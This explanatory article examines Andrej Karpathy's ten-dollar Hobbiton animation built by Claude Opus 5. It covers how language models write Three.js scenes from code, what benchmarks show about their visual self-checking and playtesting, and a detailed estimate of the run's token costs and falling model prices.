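# Cheap game worlds made on demand: what Karpathy's $10 Lord of the Rings scene shows

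## What Karpathy made and what he claimed

On 1 August 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted a short animated 3D scene on the social network X. It runs in an ordinary web browser and shows Hobbiton, the village where J. R. R. Tolkien's novel *The Lord of the Rings* begins. To make it, Karpathy gave the novel's first paragraph to Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, which wrote about 5,500 lines of code in roughly two hours on a budget of about ten dollars. He predicted that models could make whole game worlds this way, on request, for one person at a time, and that the person could enter the story as a side character or as the hero.

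A commercial game studio, by contrast, spends months or years on one world and then sells that same world to everybody. 新智元's *Opus 5一夜手搓3A级游戏，狂烧6.9亿Token* (2026), a Chinese report on the games people were making with Opus 5 that week, estimates that such work would traditionally take a team, several months and a great deal of money.

### Karpathy and his employer

Karpathy, one of the best-known people in AI, co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. From 2017 to 2022 he was Director of AI at Tesla, where, according to his website, he led the computer vision team for the Autopilot driver-assistance system. He worked at OpenAI again in 2023 and 2024, and he has also run an education startup, Eureka Labs, and made long teaching videos about how language models work. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about these models, credits him with the term "vibe coding", which means making software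 by prompting a model without reading the code it writes.

Karpathy has worked at Anthropic since May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth*. He works on pre-training, the first big stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. Anthropic sells Claude Opus 5, the model he praised, so headlines about his $10 scene also advertise his employer's product.

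Karpathy's job at Anthropic matters little for the facts of the run. He put the source code online, so anyone can play the scene, count the lines and look for faults. Anyone with access to Opus 5 can also try the same paragraph, though people who wanted to repeat the test complained that he gave the gist of his prompt and not its exact words. His forecast can't be checked this way. Sceptics can point to a long interview he gave the Dwarkesh Podcast before he joined Anthropic, which ran under the title "AGI is still a decade away". AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that could do more or less any mental work a person can. Some readers of the August post concluded that his opinions had changed with his employer.

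Maybe they had. But models improved a lot between the interview and the post, and a rough cartoon of Hobbiton isn't AGI. He also ended the post by listing what Opus 5 had got wrong, which would be unusual in an advert.

Karpathy had already made a similar argument about apps. In June, Willison (2026) quoted him on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. Karpathy wrote that working software now comes out "on a tap" and that he felt his own demand for it growing, including for "bespoke single-use apps". His August post extends the argument to game worlds.

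### The run

A large language model, or model, is a system trained on text, and often on images, that writes text and code on request. Opus 5 worked here as an agent, which means it ran in a loop, writing files, running programs and checking the results without a new prompt at each step. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Anthropic charges by the token, so a token budget limits both the length of a job and its price. Karpathy set a limit of one million tokens and asked for a rendering in Three.js, a free JavaScript library for drawing 3D graphics in a web browser.

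The ten dollars is his rough price for that limit, but press accounts quickly reported it as the actual cost. The key points at the top of The Decoder's article put the total cost at roughly ten dollars, as does a Turkish report, Donanım Günlüğü's *Claude Opus 5, Yüzüklerin Efendisi’ni İki Saatte Oyuna Dönüştürdü* (2026).

Opus 5 built what the viewer sees out of code. Developers of 3D games normally start from assets, which are ready-made parts such as 3D models, texture images and sound files. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt to game AI* explained that the Opus 5 demos of that summer instead use code to compute the shapes while the program runs and to make the textures, and that one HTML file can hold everything. Producing shapes, textures or levels by running code instead of making them by hand is called procedural generation.

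Karpathy's scene is of the same kind. In remarks quoted in Benzinga's *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Has Moved Beyond Simple Prompts* (2026), he said Opus 5 had to set out all the "polygon assets" by their x, y and z coordinates and then write the code that animates them. He found it a little amazing that this worked at all. Polygons are the flat faces that make up a 3D object, and the coordinates set the object's position. The coordinates of a house, a hill and a hobbit have to be consistent with one another, or the hobbit ends up inside the hill.

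ElevenLabs, a company that sells computer-generated speech, supplied the audio, so it is fair to describe the build as one model plus one outside service. A budget counted in Claude's tokens does not include the cost of the audio.

### What a viewer sees

The scene is a blocky, low-detail Shire, with animation that follows the story as the audio plays. Bag End, the home of the hobbit Bilbo Baggins, sits under a dome of turf and looks much like the one in Peter Jackson's films. Some of its windows float in the air, detached from the house. Small cubes that might be bees or butterflies flutter about, and at least one viewer liked them best. Bilbo vanishes and reappears, and a ring appears at the end.

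The vanishing isn't in the first paragraph of Tolkien's opening chapter, which is a single sentence in which Bilbo announces a party for his eleventy-first birthday and Hobbiton talks about it. The next paragraph mentions his disappearance, but there it means that he once left home on a long journey and returned. So either Karpathy pasted in a little more text than he mentioned, or Opus 5 filled out the story from what it had learned about the book in training. The ring suggests the second explanation, at least in part, since neither paragraph mentions a ring.

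Viewers can apparently only watch the scene. InternetUA's *Незграбно, але цікаво* (2026), a Ukrainian report, calls it interactive but names no controls. Donanım Günlüğü says in its headline that the novel was turned into a game, but calls the result a demo in the article. The Decoder reports that people can play the scene back and modify it, but modifying it means editing the source code. The scene's web address includes the word "movie", which seems the right description.

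The forecast depends on the difference between a scene, a game world and a game. A scene is a 3D setting that plays, or that people can look at, with no goals and little or nothing for the viewer to do. In a game world, a player can move around and act, and the program keeps track of what the player has done. A game is a game world with rules, goals and challenges that make it worth playing. By these definitions, Karpathy made a scene but was talking about game worlds.

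### What the post argues

Karpathy began by mentioning the joke test of asking a model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, which he thinks is starting to become too easy for models. He then described the run and called the result "kind of janky but fun". "Janky" is slang for clumsy and slightly broken.

Karpathy wrote that nobody in their right mind would spend the time to make something this custom. But large language models (LLMs) can do the work because, in his words, "LLMs have all the stamina and patience in the world." He argued that projects "no one would ever do" therefore become things you try on a whim because they are nearly free.

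Taken literally, the first half of that is wrong, because Jackson's film crews built Bag End in great detail. But they were building for an audience of many millions. Karpathy surely meant that hardly anybody makes a Hobbiton by hand for one viewer on a Saturday and then throws it away. His point is about which projects are worth somebody's time, and it holds even if the model's work is no better than the film crew's, as long as the model makes something a person would otherwise have gone without.

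Karpathy then turned to games. He suggested that a user could enter *The Lord of the Rings* as a bystander or as the protagonist, in something like "an ephemeral GTA of X on demand", and he joked about "GTA Hobbiton". GTA is *Grand Theft Auto*, a series of crime games set in large open cities where the player can go nearly anywhere and cause trouble. "Ephemeral" means that the world is discarded once nobody wants it. Such a game would go far beyond the animation with floating windows that Karpathy had shown, since the *Grand Theft Auto* games are among the most expensive ever made.

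Karpathy ended by noting that Opus 5 could not watch its own animation or play in the scene. Because it had to check its work through slow rounds of screenshots, it missed some mistakes and left the scene rough. He counted video and gameplay among the abilities he still finds lacking in models.

Some reports attributed things to Karpathy that he didn't say. In its summary, The Decoder reports that he called the result more of a "vibe check" (an informal look that yields an impression but no score) than a hard benchmark. In the body of the article, that judgement is the writer's own, and it also covers the browser games that other users were making with Opus 5. Karpathy did present the scene as a kind of test, the successor to the pelican, so the summary makes him sound more modest about it than he was. InternetUA, whose paraphrase of the post is otherwise the fullest, took "three js" to mean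 three JavaScript versions of the text. These are small slips, but a reader who saw only the headlines could believe that Karpathy had received a finished game for ten dollars and dismissed it as a bit of fun, when he had received an animation and took it quite seriously as a sign of what comes next.

Karpathy went on to have a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, build an interactive map of the United States from 31 public data sources in late November, as IBTimes UK's *AI Superstar Andrej Karpathy Lets Claude Write 45,000 Lines of Code* (2026) reported. The job took seven hours and produced about eight times as much code as Hobbiton, but some areas of the country were missing. The headline compares the map to a strategy game, but it is not a game, although users can interact with it.

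### The argument in five premises

Karpathy was writing a social media post and never numbered his steps. Set out in order, his forecast needs five things to be true.

1. The build was nearly free. This premise has the most behind it. Karpathy spent a short request and a token budget of about ten dollars, and he hired no artist or programmer. "Free" covers two savings here, money and human patience, and his post leans at least as hard on the patience.

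2. A scene like this can grow into a game world. Karpathy offered no step between the two. Nothing in his Hobbiton reacts to anybody, and the weakness he named himself, that the model can't play what it builds, hurts this premise more than any of the others. A wrong window shows up in a screenshot. A door that won't open for the player shows up only when somebody tries it.

3. A model can make the world when somebody asks for it. Two hours is very fast for a 3D animation and rather slow for a person who wants to play this evening. "On demand" could mean a wait of hours, or it could mean a world that takes shape as the player walks through it, and Karpathy didn't choose between them.

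4. A model can fit the world to one person. The Hobbiton scene gives only thin support for this. Karpathy picked the paragraph, and as far as his account goes nothing else about him went into the result. He also picked one of the most filmed and illustrated books there is, so a model had plenty to draw on besides his text.

5. People will want it. Karpathy took this for granted, perhaps because his own appetite for cheap software had been growing since June. The early reactions point both ways. Many viewers found the clip charming, while people who had tried other games made by models complained that they looked good in a video and were dull to play. And enjoying a free clip that somebody else ordered is weak evidence that anyone would order a world for themselves, wait for it, and come back for a second one.

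## How a language model builds a 3D scene from code

Opus 5 wrote a 5,500-line program that draws Hobbiton. Each time somebody opens the page, the browser on their computer runs the program and works out the picture again from numbers, so the model had to describe the whole village in code.

### From a sentence to shapes

Tolkien's opening sentence gives no size, shape or colour for Bilbo, his house or the village, so the model first has to choose what to show, perhaps a hill with a round door in it and some neighbours gossiping by a fence. It also needs knowledge of how such things look and move. *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI from rough color blocks* (Kobsik, 2026) mentions how wind moves through a field of grass, which the model has to supply because the prompt doesn't.

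The model then builds the shapes. Three.js has ready-made solids such as spheres, boxes, cylinders and rings, and a model can make many objects by combining them. *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes the code that Fable 5 wrote for a guard dog. The body is a sphere stretched to one and a half times its length. The head is a smaller sphere at (0, 0.85, 0.62), which is centred from left to right, 0.85 units up and 0.62 forward. Each leg is a cylinder 0.34 units tall, with its centre at half that height, 0.17, so the paws touch the ground. When the dog moves, a sine wave swings the legs in diagonal pairs, the way a real dog trots.

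Solids like these don't make good hillsides or water, so the program computes a surface for those. It takes a grid of points, works out each point's height from a formula, and joins neighbouring points into triangles. *WorldBench* (Bakshi, 2026), a test of Three.js worlds written by models, lists noise functions for terrain and particle systems for weather as the usual ingredients. Noise functions are formulas that give smooth but random-looking bumps, and particle systems are swarms of tiny moving dots.

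Such code takes up very little space. In November 2026 the developer Maksymilian Dendura had Claude Fable 5.2 build an underwater world, Abyssal Garden, from a 40-line prompt. Tom's Hardware's *Fable 5.2 creates an underwater world in a browser* gives its size as 96 KB, less than most phone photos, and its speed as 180 frames per second. The code generates all the shapes and textures. Dendura took the idea from the demoscene, a hobby community that has fitted animated worlds into tiny programs for decades. Getting one from a short written request is new.

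### A door, a hill and a lantern

A small example shows what the model has to get right. Distances are in metres. The x axis runs to the right, y runs up, and z runs towards the viewer. Both cylinders lie on their sides and point at the viewer.

```
ground  = flat square at height 0, green
hill    = sphere, radius 10, centre (0, -6, 0), green
porch   = cylinder, radius 1.2, length 3, centre (0, 1, 6.5), brown
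door    = cylinder, radius 1, length 0.1, centre (0, 1, 8.05), yellow
hook    = box, 0.05 x 0.05 x 0.3, centre (0, 2.15, 8.15), black
lantern = sphere, radius 0.1, orange
sun     = light from the direction (0, 0.8, 0.6)
camera  = at (0, 1.6, 16), looking at (0, 1, 8)

for every frame, with t = seconds since the start:
    angle = 0.3 * sin(2 * pi * t / 1.4)
    move lantern to (0.5 * sin(angle), 2.15 - 0.5 * cos(angle), 8.3)
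    draw what the camera sees
```

The hill is the top of a ball with a radius of 10 metres. The ball's centre is six metres underground, so the part above ground is a dome four metres high and 16 metres wide.

An upright door can't sit flush against a sloping hillside. The front of the hill is at z = 8 at ground level, but at z = 6 two metres up, at the top of the door. A door at z = 8 would touch the hill at the bottom and leave a two-metre gap at the top, while at z = 7 its lower half would be hidden inside the hill. So the example adds a porch, a thick log whose back end sits inside the hill, and puts the door on the front of it. The windows that float beside Bag End in Karpathy's scene look like a similar mistake.

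Colour comes from shaders, which are small programs that the graphics chip runs for every pixel. A simple one multiplies the object's colour by how squarely the surface faces the light. The top of the hill faces straight up, (0, 1, 0). Multiplying that by the sun's direction, number by number, and adding the results gives 0.8, so the grass there appears at 80% of full brightness. The foot of the hill nearest the viewer faces (0, 0.6, 0.8) and gets 0.96. The foot at the back faces (0, 0.6, -0.8) and gets 0, which is black. These differences in brightness make the hill look round rather than like a flat green disc. Three.js has ready-made shaders for ordinary materials, but a language model can write its own, and another line or two would vary the green from place to place so that it looks like turf.

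The camera is also a position and a direction. Objects look smaller in proportion to their distance from it, so moving the camera from eight metres away to four makes the door twice as tall on the screen. To fly the viewer into the village, the program changes the camera's coordinates a little in every frame.

That happens in the loop at the bottom. A typical screen shows 60 frames a second, and for each frame the program calculates where everything should be and redraws the whole picture. The lantern starts by hanging straight down. After 0.35 seconds it has swung 15 centimetres to the right and risen about two, after 0.7 seconds it is back in the middle, and after 1.4 seconds, or 84 frames, the cycle starts again. A real lantern on a half-metre chain also takes about 1.4 seconds, so the model must have learned some physics in training, or at least that number.

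### The usual way to build it

In a studio, an artist would make the door's shape and a picture of its wood grain in a program such as Blender. A game engine such as Unity, Unreal or Godot then loads these assets and provides collisions, gravity and lighting. Chi, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GameDevBench* that even a character like Mario needs separate animations for standing, running and jumping, an invisible collision shape, scripts and sounds. They gave agents 333 jobs of this kind in Godot. The agents often picked the wrong picture from a sheet of animation frames, such as a walking pose when the job called for an attack.

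A scene made only of code avoids that mistake, because a model that wrote four legs into a list doesn't have to recognise them in a picture. But the model has to write everything else too. In the Opus 5 demos that Kobsik describes, this included the controls and even the physics, which developers normally leave to an engine. The result is at least code that people can open and change, whereas a neural world model generates each video frame directly.

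Code also suits some subjects better than others. *ReWorldBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on rebuilding realistic rooms and outdoor places from pictures by writing Python code for Blender. Even the four strongest simplified the folds and curves of upholstered furniture. The best score for visual quality was 56 out of 100, against 93 for physical plausibility. Karpathy's blocky Shire was an easier subject. He also gave the model text instead of a picture, so any plausible hill would do for Hobbiton. *Frontier3DBench* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 145 building tasks, and all of them did better at making an object or a scene from a description than at copying one from an image.

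### Checking by screenshot

The model can't see the result while it writes the code. An agent can check its work by opening the page in a browser, saving a screenshot and looking at it as an image. It compares the image with what it meant to build, edits the code and runs the page again. In *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents build whole games, the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6 looked at the screen 2,998 times over 140 tasks, or about 21 times per game.

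Fable 5 worked this way on Willison's raccoon game. Its screenshots at phone width showed that the raccoon had disappeared from view, and it fixed the problem. Finding another bug required a script that played through the game. An invisible layer on the winning screen blocked every tap on the button for the next night, but the button would look normal in a screenshot.

To test the dog, Fable 5 wrote a script that put the player six units away, waited two seconds, printed the positions, waited three more seconds and took one picture. This is a decent test of whether the dog chases the player, but it doesn't show how the dog runs. Fable 5 also missed a fault that is visible in a picture. On a desktop screen, only the top third of the title image appears, so the raccoon is cut off.

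A chair floating above the floor is visible in a single screenshot if the camera is in the right place, though a door two metres in front of its hill can look fine from straight ahead. But a single screenshot can't show whether something moves at the right speed. If the model had typed 14 instead of 1.4 in the lantern's formula, the lantern would swing ten times too slowly, but it would pass through the same positions, so every frame would look right. Several screenshots don't always help. Even with the correct number, frames taken every 0.7 seconds from the start would catch the lantern in the middle of its swing each time, and it would seem not to move.

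A jerky walk is also hard to detect from a single frame, because the pose can look right even when the movement to the next frame is jerky. A control that feels wrong is even harder to detect, because the fault may be a delay of a fifth of a second between the key press and the jump, and a picture of the game doesn't show the key press.

Bakshi caught a model making this sort of mistake while acting as a judge. It looked at frames from two generated jungles and reported falling rain in both. Between frames, 38.4% of the pixels changed in one jungle and 0.0% in the other, where the rain was visible but didn't move.

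Karpathy had a point when he complained that Opus 5 could neither watch its own animation nor play in the scene. Those limits would explain bad timing or awkward movement, but not the floating windows, which would be visible in any decent screenshot of Bag End.

### How much looking helps

Letting a model look at pictures of its own work improves static scenes only a little. Wang and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, inspect and revise 20 scenes this way. After three rounds, the average score had risen from 72.48 to 74.04 out of 100, but seven scenes were worse than at the start. The agents often identified a problem without fixing it. Many adjusted the lighting but left misplaced furniture where it was.

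The same benchmark includes a repair task, in which the agent has to find and correct faults that the researchers added to a finished scene. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.5 out of 100, and no other model got above 40. Some models put a floating chair back on the floor but left two other objects intersecting.

Two other tests support the same conclusion. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra drew flat images by writing code. When the model could see the canvas, 85.6% of the images passed a check of their structure, and 83.0% passed when it couldn't. *VibePrevisBench* (2026), which covers animated Blender scenes, replaced every image that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash received with a line of text. On eight tasks that began from a script, this lowered the average score by 0.8 points, far less than the normal spread between tasks. On five tasks that involved copying a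 video, replacing the video with an accurate written description raised the score by 15.6 points. Five tasks is a small sample, but the result suggests that the model has more trouble seeing what is in a scene than writing the code for it.

This makes some sense, because a model that has put a leg at a height of 0.17 already has the leg's position in its code. A picture mostly helps when the model has miscalculated, and even then the model has to work out which of several thousand lines to change.

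For games the gain is bigger. GPT-5.4 solved 41.1% of the Godot jobs set by Chi and colleagues without extra visual help, and 52.0% when it could take screenshots of the editor and record video of the running game. For three models the researchers also tested the two aids separately (the figures are the percentage of jobs solved):

| Model | No extra help | Editor screenshots | Video of the game | Both |
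|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 18.6 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36.9 | 37.8 | 43.2 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.4 | 45.4 | 46.9 | 44.1 |

Video beat screenshots in every comparison, and it also beat video and screenshots together. Part of the gain may come from the better viewpoint rather than from seeing motion, because the video shows what the game's camera sees and the editor screenshots don't. The models tested are also fairly old by now.

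### How well the worlds work

How a generated world looks is a poor guide to whether it works. *WorldCoder-Bench* (2026) contains 2,026 tasks, each of which asks for a Three.js world in a single HTML file. A script then clicks, drags and presses keys, and checks whether the numbers inside the program change as they should. On the 205 hardest tasks, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 27.8%. It passed 66% of the checks for whether the controls and objects were there, but only 26% of the checks on what happens when somebody uses them. When a model judged the same worlds from screenshots, its verdicts had essentially no correlation with the test results.

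The 27.8% figure probably makes the models look worse than they are. They had one attempt and couldn't run their code. The test also requires each program to report its state under fixed names. Many of the total failures came from programs that got the names or formats wrong, errors a player would never notice.

Bakshi used newer models and asked for a scene more like Karpathy's, a floating island of blocks with ten landscapes, running water, weather and seasons. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 211 points out of 280, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 200. These are good results given that the models could correct crashes but never saw a picture of their islands. But each model built only one island, and the scoring is noisy enough that small gaps mean little.

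Bakshi's judge looked for each required item both in the code and in pictures of the running world, and the two checks disagreed for 32% of the items. In most of these cases, the code for the item existed but no picture showed it. Sometimes the camera had missed a small object. A program can also contain a complete function for making cacti but never call it, so the desert has no cacti.

Lin and colleagues' results matter most for the step from a scene to a game world. Fifteen of their tasks asked for a world in the Unreal engine that a player can walk around and use. A separate program tested each world while a character moved through it. The worlds scored an average of 83 out of 100 on single mechanisms, such as a door or a lever, but only 21 on whether moving parts had room to move. They scored 30 on activities in which one action has to count towards a later one, such as fetching a key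 and then unlocking a gate with it. The tests included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so models newer than Opus 5 still had the problem.

### Watching and playing since August

Agents can now do a good part of what Karpathy missed, if they are given the tools. To check motion, they usually record the running program and cut the recording into frames. *AnimWeb-Bench* (2026), a November paper on animated web pages, describes an agent that records its own page, compares frames with a reference video and corrects the timing before it delivers the page. *Video-Coder* (2026) uses software for some of the checks. After each edit, the software renders a draft of the Blender animation and reports empty frames, videos in which nothing moves, and objects that leave the picture. A still frame can't show that nothing moves, and none of these three checks depends on the model's ability to interpret images.

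Agents could already play their own games before Karpathy's post. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (May 2026), one agent writes a game and another plays it through the screen and sends back a list of fixes. The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, all older than Opus 5, and scores rose with each of three rounds. Karpathy was therefore describing the set-up he used, and a more elaborate one might have caught some of the faults. *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (November 2026) uses play to find faults that don't show in screenshots, such as a stiff figure that slides through an action instead of moving its limbs.

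*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) gives the clearest numbers on newer models. It hid 48 defects in games and had agents play them. The two best models, Astra and Argon, each found 31 of the defects, and Astra also found 11 bugs that nobody had planted. Hardly any of Astra's reports were false alarms. A studio can set up this kind of testing without a research team.

But unlike a planted defect, the way a game feels to play has no right answer. The agents can also use tools that read the game's internal state, which quickly reveal that a jump failed but not that it felt sluggish. The researchers recommend the system for the most routine testing and leave many other kinds to people.

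## What the ten dollars paid for

In its narrowest sense, "cheap" means a small bill for tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists Opus 5's prices at the end of August, which hadn't changed since its launch in July. Per million tokens, input (the text and images sent to the model) cost $5, output (what the model writes) cost $25, and cached input (text the model has already received and reads again) cost $0.50.

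A million tokens could therefore cost anything from 50 cents to $25, depending on the mix. Karpathy didn't specify the mix, but his figure of about ten dollars allows a rough estimate.

### A rough split of the million

Leave caching aside for the moment, and suppose that ten dollars was the exact price of exactly a million tokens. If x is the share of output, then

5(1 − x) + 25x = 10, which gives x = 0.25.

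So Opus 5 would have read 750,000 tokens for $3.75 and written 250,000 for $6.25. This estimate is sensitive to rounding in the price. If the true price was $8, output would be 15% of the tokens instead of 25%, and if it was $12, output would be 35%.

An output of 250,000 tokens seems plausible for a two-hour run. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article on the launch, gives the model's output speed as 52.8 tokens a second. At that speed, 250,000 tokens take about 79 minutes, which leaves about 41 minutes for opening the page, taking screenshots and reading.

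At the same speed, one copy of Opus 5 would take more than five hours to write a million tokens, which rules out the top of the price range for a single copy. Writing for two hours without a pause, it would produce about 380,000 tokens, which would cost $9.50. Several copies working in parallel could write more, and Opus 5 does sometimes hand parts of a job to helpers.

Anthropic also sells a fast mode that runs about 2.5 times as fast at double the price. By these estimates, it would have finished the Hobbiton scene about 47 minutes sooner, for $20.

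Ten dollars is a fairly ordinary price for a coding job. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 cost an average of $8.23 per task on CursorBench 3.2, a programming test from the company that makes the Cursor code editor.

### The finished code was the smaller part

If a line of JavaScript takes 10 to 12 tokens, the 5,500 lines of Hobbiton come to between 55,000 and 66,000 tokens. Writing them once would take about 20 minutes and cost around $1.50.

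The assumption could be too low. Anthropic warns that its models since Opus 4.7 split text into smaller pieces and may use up to 35% more tokens for the same text. Even with 35% more, the program has at most 89,000 tokens, which cost $2.23. So roughly two thirds or more of the estimated output isn't in the file Karpathy posted.

Much of the missing output was probably reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking AI bills, says Anthropic charges for reasoning at the output rate even if nobody reads it. The rest would be code that Opus 5 later replaced, plus the commands for running the page and taking screenshots. The input included those screenshots, any error messages and a lot of text that the model reread.

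### What caching does to the bill

An agent works in steps. At each step, the software around the model resends it the whole conversation, including the code so far and the earlier screenshots, so the model has more to process as the job goes on.

In a hypothetical run, Opus 5 takes 60 steps, writes 150,000 tokens and receives another 100,000 in screenshots and error messages. The conversation grows to 250,000 tokens and averages about 125,000 over the run, so rereading it at each step adds up to about 7.5 million tokens.

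| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 150,000 | $25.00 | $3.75 |
| Storing new material in the cache | 250,000 | $6.25 | $1.56 |
| Rereading from the cache | 7,500,000 | $0.50 | $3.75 |
| Total | | | $9.06 |

A cache stores the results of work the model has already done on a text, so the model doesn't repeat it at every step. Without a cache, all that rereading would cost the full $5 per million, and the total would be $42.50.

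The saving depends on how quickly requests follow one another. Storage at $6.25 per million tokens lasts five minutes, and each new request renews it. If the model spends six minutes on one step, the next request has to store everything again. Near the end of the example run, that would cost $1.56 instead of about 13 cents.

Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, puts cache reads at 96% to 99% of a coding agent's "total token expenditure". That looks too high as a share of cost. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 60% and its other token prices by 20%. If cache reads made up 96% of a typical bill, those cuts would have reduced the bill by 58%. Anthropic estimates a saving of about 40%, and part of that comes from the new model using fewer tokens, so cache reads probably make up half of a typical bill or less. In the example, they are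 95% of the tokens and 41% of the cost, so Woolf's figure makes more sense as a share of tokens.

### What the million may have counted

Karpathy described a budget, and Opus 5 may have stopped well short of it. Nor did he explain which tokens counted towards it.

Each token probably counted only once toward the million. The finished program is at least 55,000 tokens long by the estimate above. If rereading counted, each step after the program was in the conversation would add at least that many tokens, and about 17 steps would use up the rest of the million. That seems too few for a two-hour job with repeated rounds of screenshots. The software could instead have trimmed the conversation along the way, but that is less likely.

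Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that lets programmers give the model a token budget for a whole job. The model's reasoning, commands, command results and final text count toward the budget, but material that the software sends again doesn't. The 60-step example would use 250,000 tokens of that budget, even though the model reads 31 times as many.

Under this way of counting, a million-token budget can cost far more than ten dollars. If Opus 5 had used all of it over 100 steps, with 250,000 tokens of output and an average conversation length of 500,000 tokens, the run would have cost $37.50, including $25 for rereading the conversation. A run half the size of the 60-step example, with half as many steps, would cost about $3.60 but leave little room for anything besides the finished code. So the list price of Karpathy's run was probably between $4 and $40. A hobbyist could afford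 any price in that range, but "nearly free" fits the lower end better.

Anthropic's setting is also advisory. The model adjusts its work to a countdown but can exceed the limit. Karpathy may have used another method, since he didn't name his tool and the setting doesn't work in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool.

Karpathy may not have paid list price, since he works for Anthropic, which might charge him nothing. Outsiders can also get Opus 5 through a subscription, which starts at $20 a month and has no per-token charge within the plan's limits. Anyone who repeats the run through Anthropic's developer API pays list price, so that is the fairer figure to use.

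### Costs outside the bill

ElevenLabs charges separately for the audio, though for a short narration the amount is probably small.

Karpathy's own time may well have cost more than the tokens. At $60 an hour, ten minutes of work costs $10, as much as the whole budget, and he had to write the request, watch the result and decide it was good enough to post. He didn't need the patience to sit through the two hours in between, which was the saving he cared about.

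Failed attempts matter more to his forecast. He described one run and didn't mention any others. If a person has to order three scenes to get one worth keeping, a good scene costs $30 and takes six hours. The Hobbiton he posted is rough, which suggests that he wasn't very choosy, but we can't tell from one published success how often such runs fail.

The scene also relies on Three.js, a free library that does the drawing. Its developers have given away years of work, and without it Opus 5 would have had to write much more code. Somebody building Hobbiton by hand would use the same library, so it isn't a hidden subsidy for AI in particular.

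Showing the scene to more people costs almost nothing, since Karpathy needs no more tokens for the thousandth viewer than for the first.

### The same run at later prices

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, less than two months after Karpathy's post. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, the model costs $4 for input, $20 for output and $0.20 for cached input, per million tokens. If it saves 40%, as the company estimates, Karpathy's scene would cost about six dollars instead of ten.

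Woolf lists the prices of other models up to October. The table applies these prices to the simple split of 750,000 input tokens and 250,000 output tokens, and to the 60-step example with caching. For non-Anthropic models, storing text in the cache is assumed to cost the same as ordinary input.

| Model | Input / output / cached input, per million tokens | Simple split | 60 steps with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
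| Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 / $0.50 | $10.00 | $9.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 / $0.20 | $8.00 | $5.75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 / $0.25 | $20.00 | $12.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 / $1 | $20.00 | $17.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 / $0.10 | $4.00 | $2.75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 / $0.01 | $0.20 | $0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 / $0.28 / $0.0028 | $0.18 | $0.10 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The row uses its April launch price, which DeepSeek raised in August. Prices at the expensive end have also changed. Anthropic now charges $0.20 for cached input on Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, and its stated ratio between cached and ordinary input prices implies $8 for ordinary input.

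The table uses the same token count for every model, but some models certainly need more tokens than others. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6, even though their token prices were the same.

The cheapest models may also be unable to do the job. Luna could make about 50 attempts for the price of one run with Opus 5, but a person would have to look through all 50, and perhaps none would be any good. GPT-6.1 Sol seems more promising. Woolf finds it comparable to Astra, and Wang and colleagues have already had it build and revise realistic scenes with fair results. It could plausibly build a blocky Shire for about three dollars.

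### How fast the price is falling

The cost of the 60-step example fell 70% from Opus 5 to GPT-6.1 Sol, in a little over two months. This compares only two models during a price war, so longer price records are a better guide.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The lowest price fell by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. A score of 75% on one set of difficult science questions cost 30 cents per question in early 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

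The decline is fastest when a level of ability is new, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter after two years. If scenes like Hobbiton followed the average rate, Karpathy's ten-dollar scene would cost less than 80 cents by August 2027. It would cost a little over two dollars at the slow rate and about 13 cents at the fast rate.

Other studies of fixed ability mostly agree on the order of magnitude:

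- Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a fall of 5 to 10 times a year on tests that included software engineering.
- *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* reports that on WeirdML, a coding test, the cost of reaching a given accuracy often dropped more than a hundredfold in two years.
- CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* puts the fall at about 30 times over the year to August 2026. It uses the measured cost of whole tasks, so it takes account of how many tokens each model needs.

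Two papers that use economists' price indexes find a much slower fall. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the price of tokens from a model of constant quality falls by 71% a year, a factor of about 3.4. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) covers January 2025 to July 2026, before most of the recent cuts, and its results imply a fall of about 40% a year.

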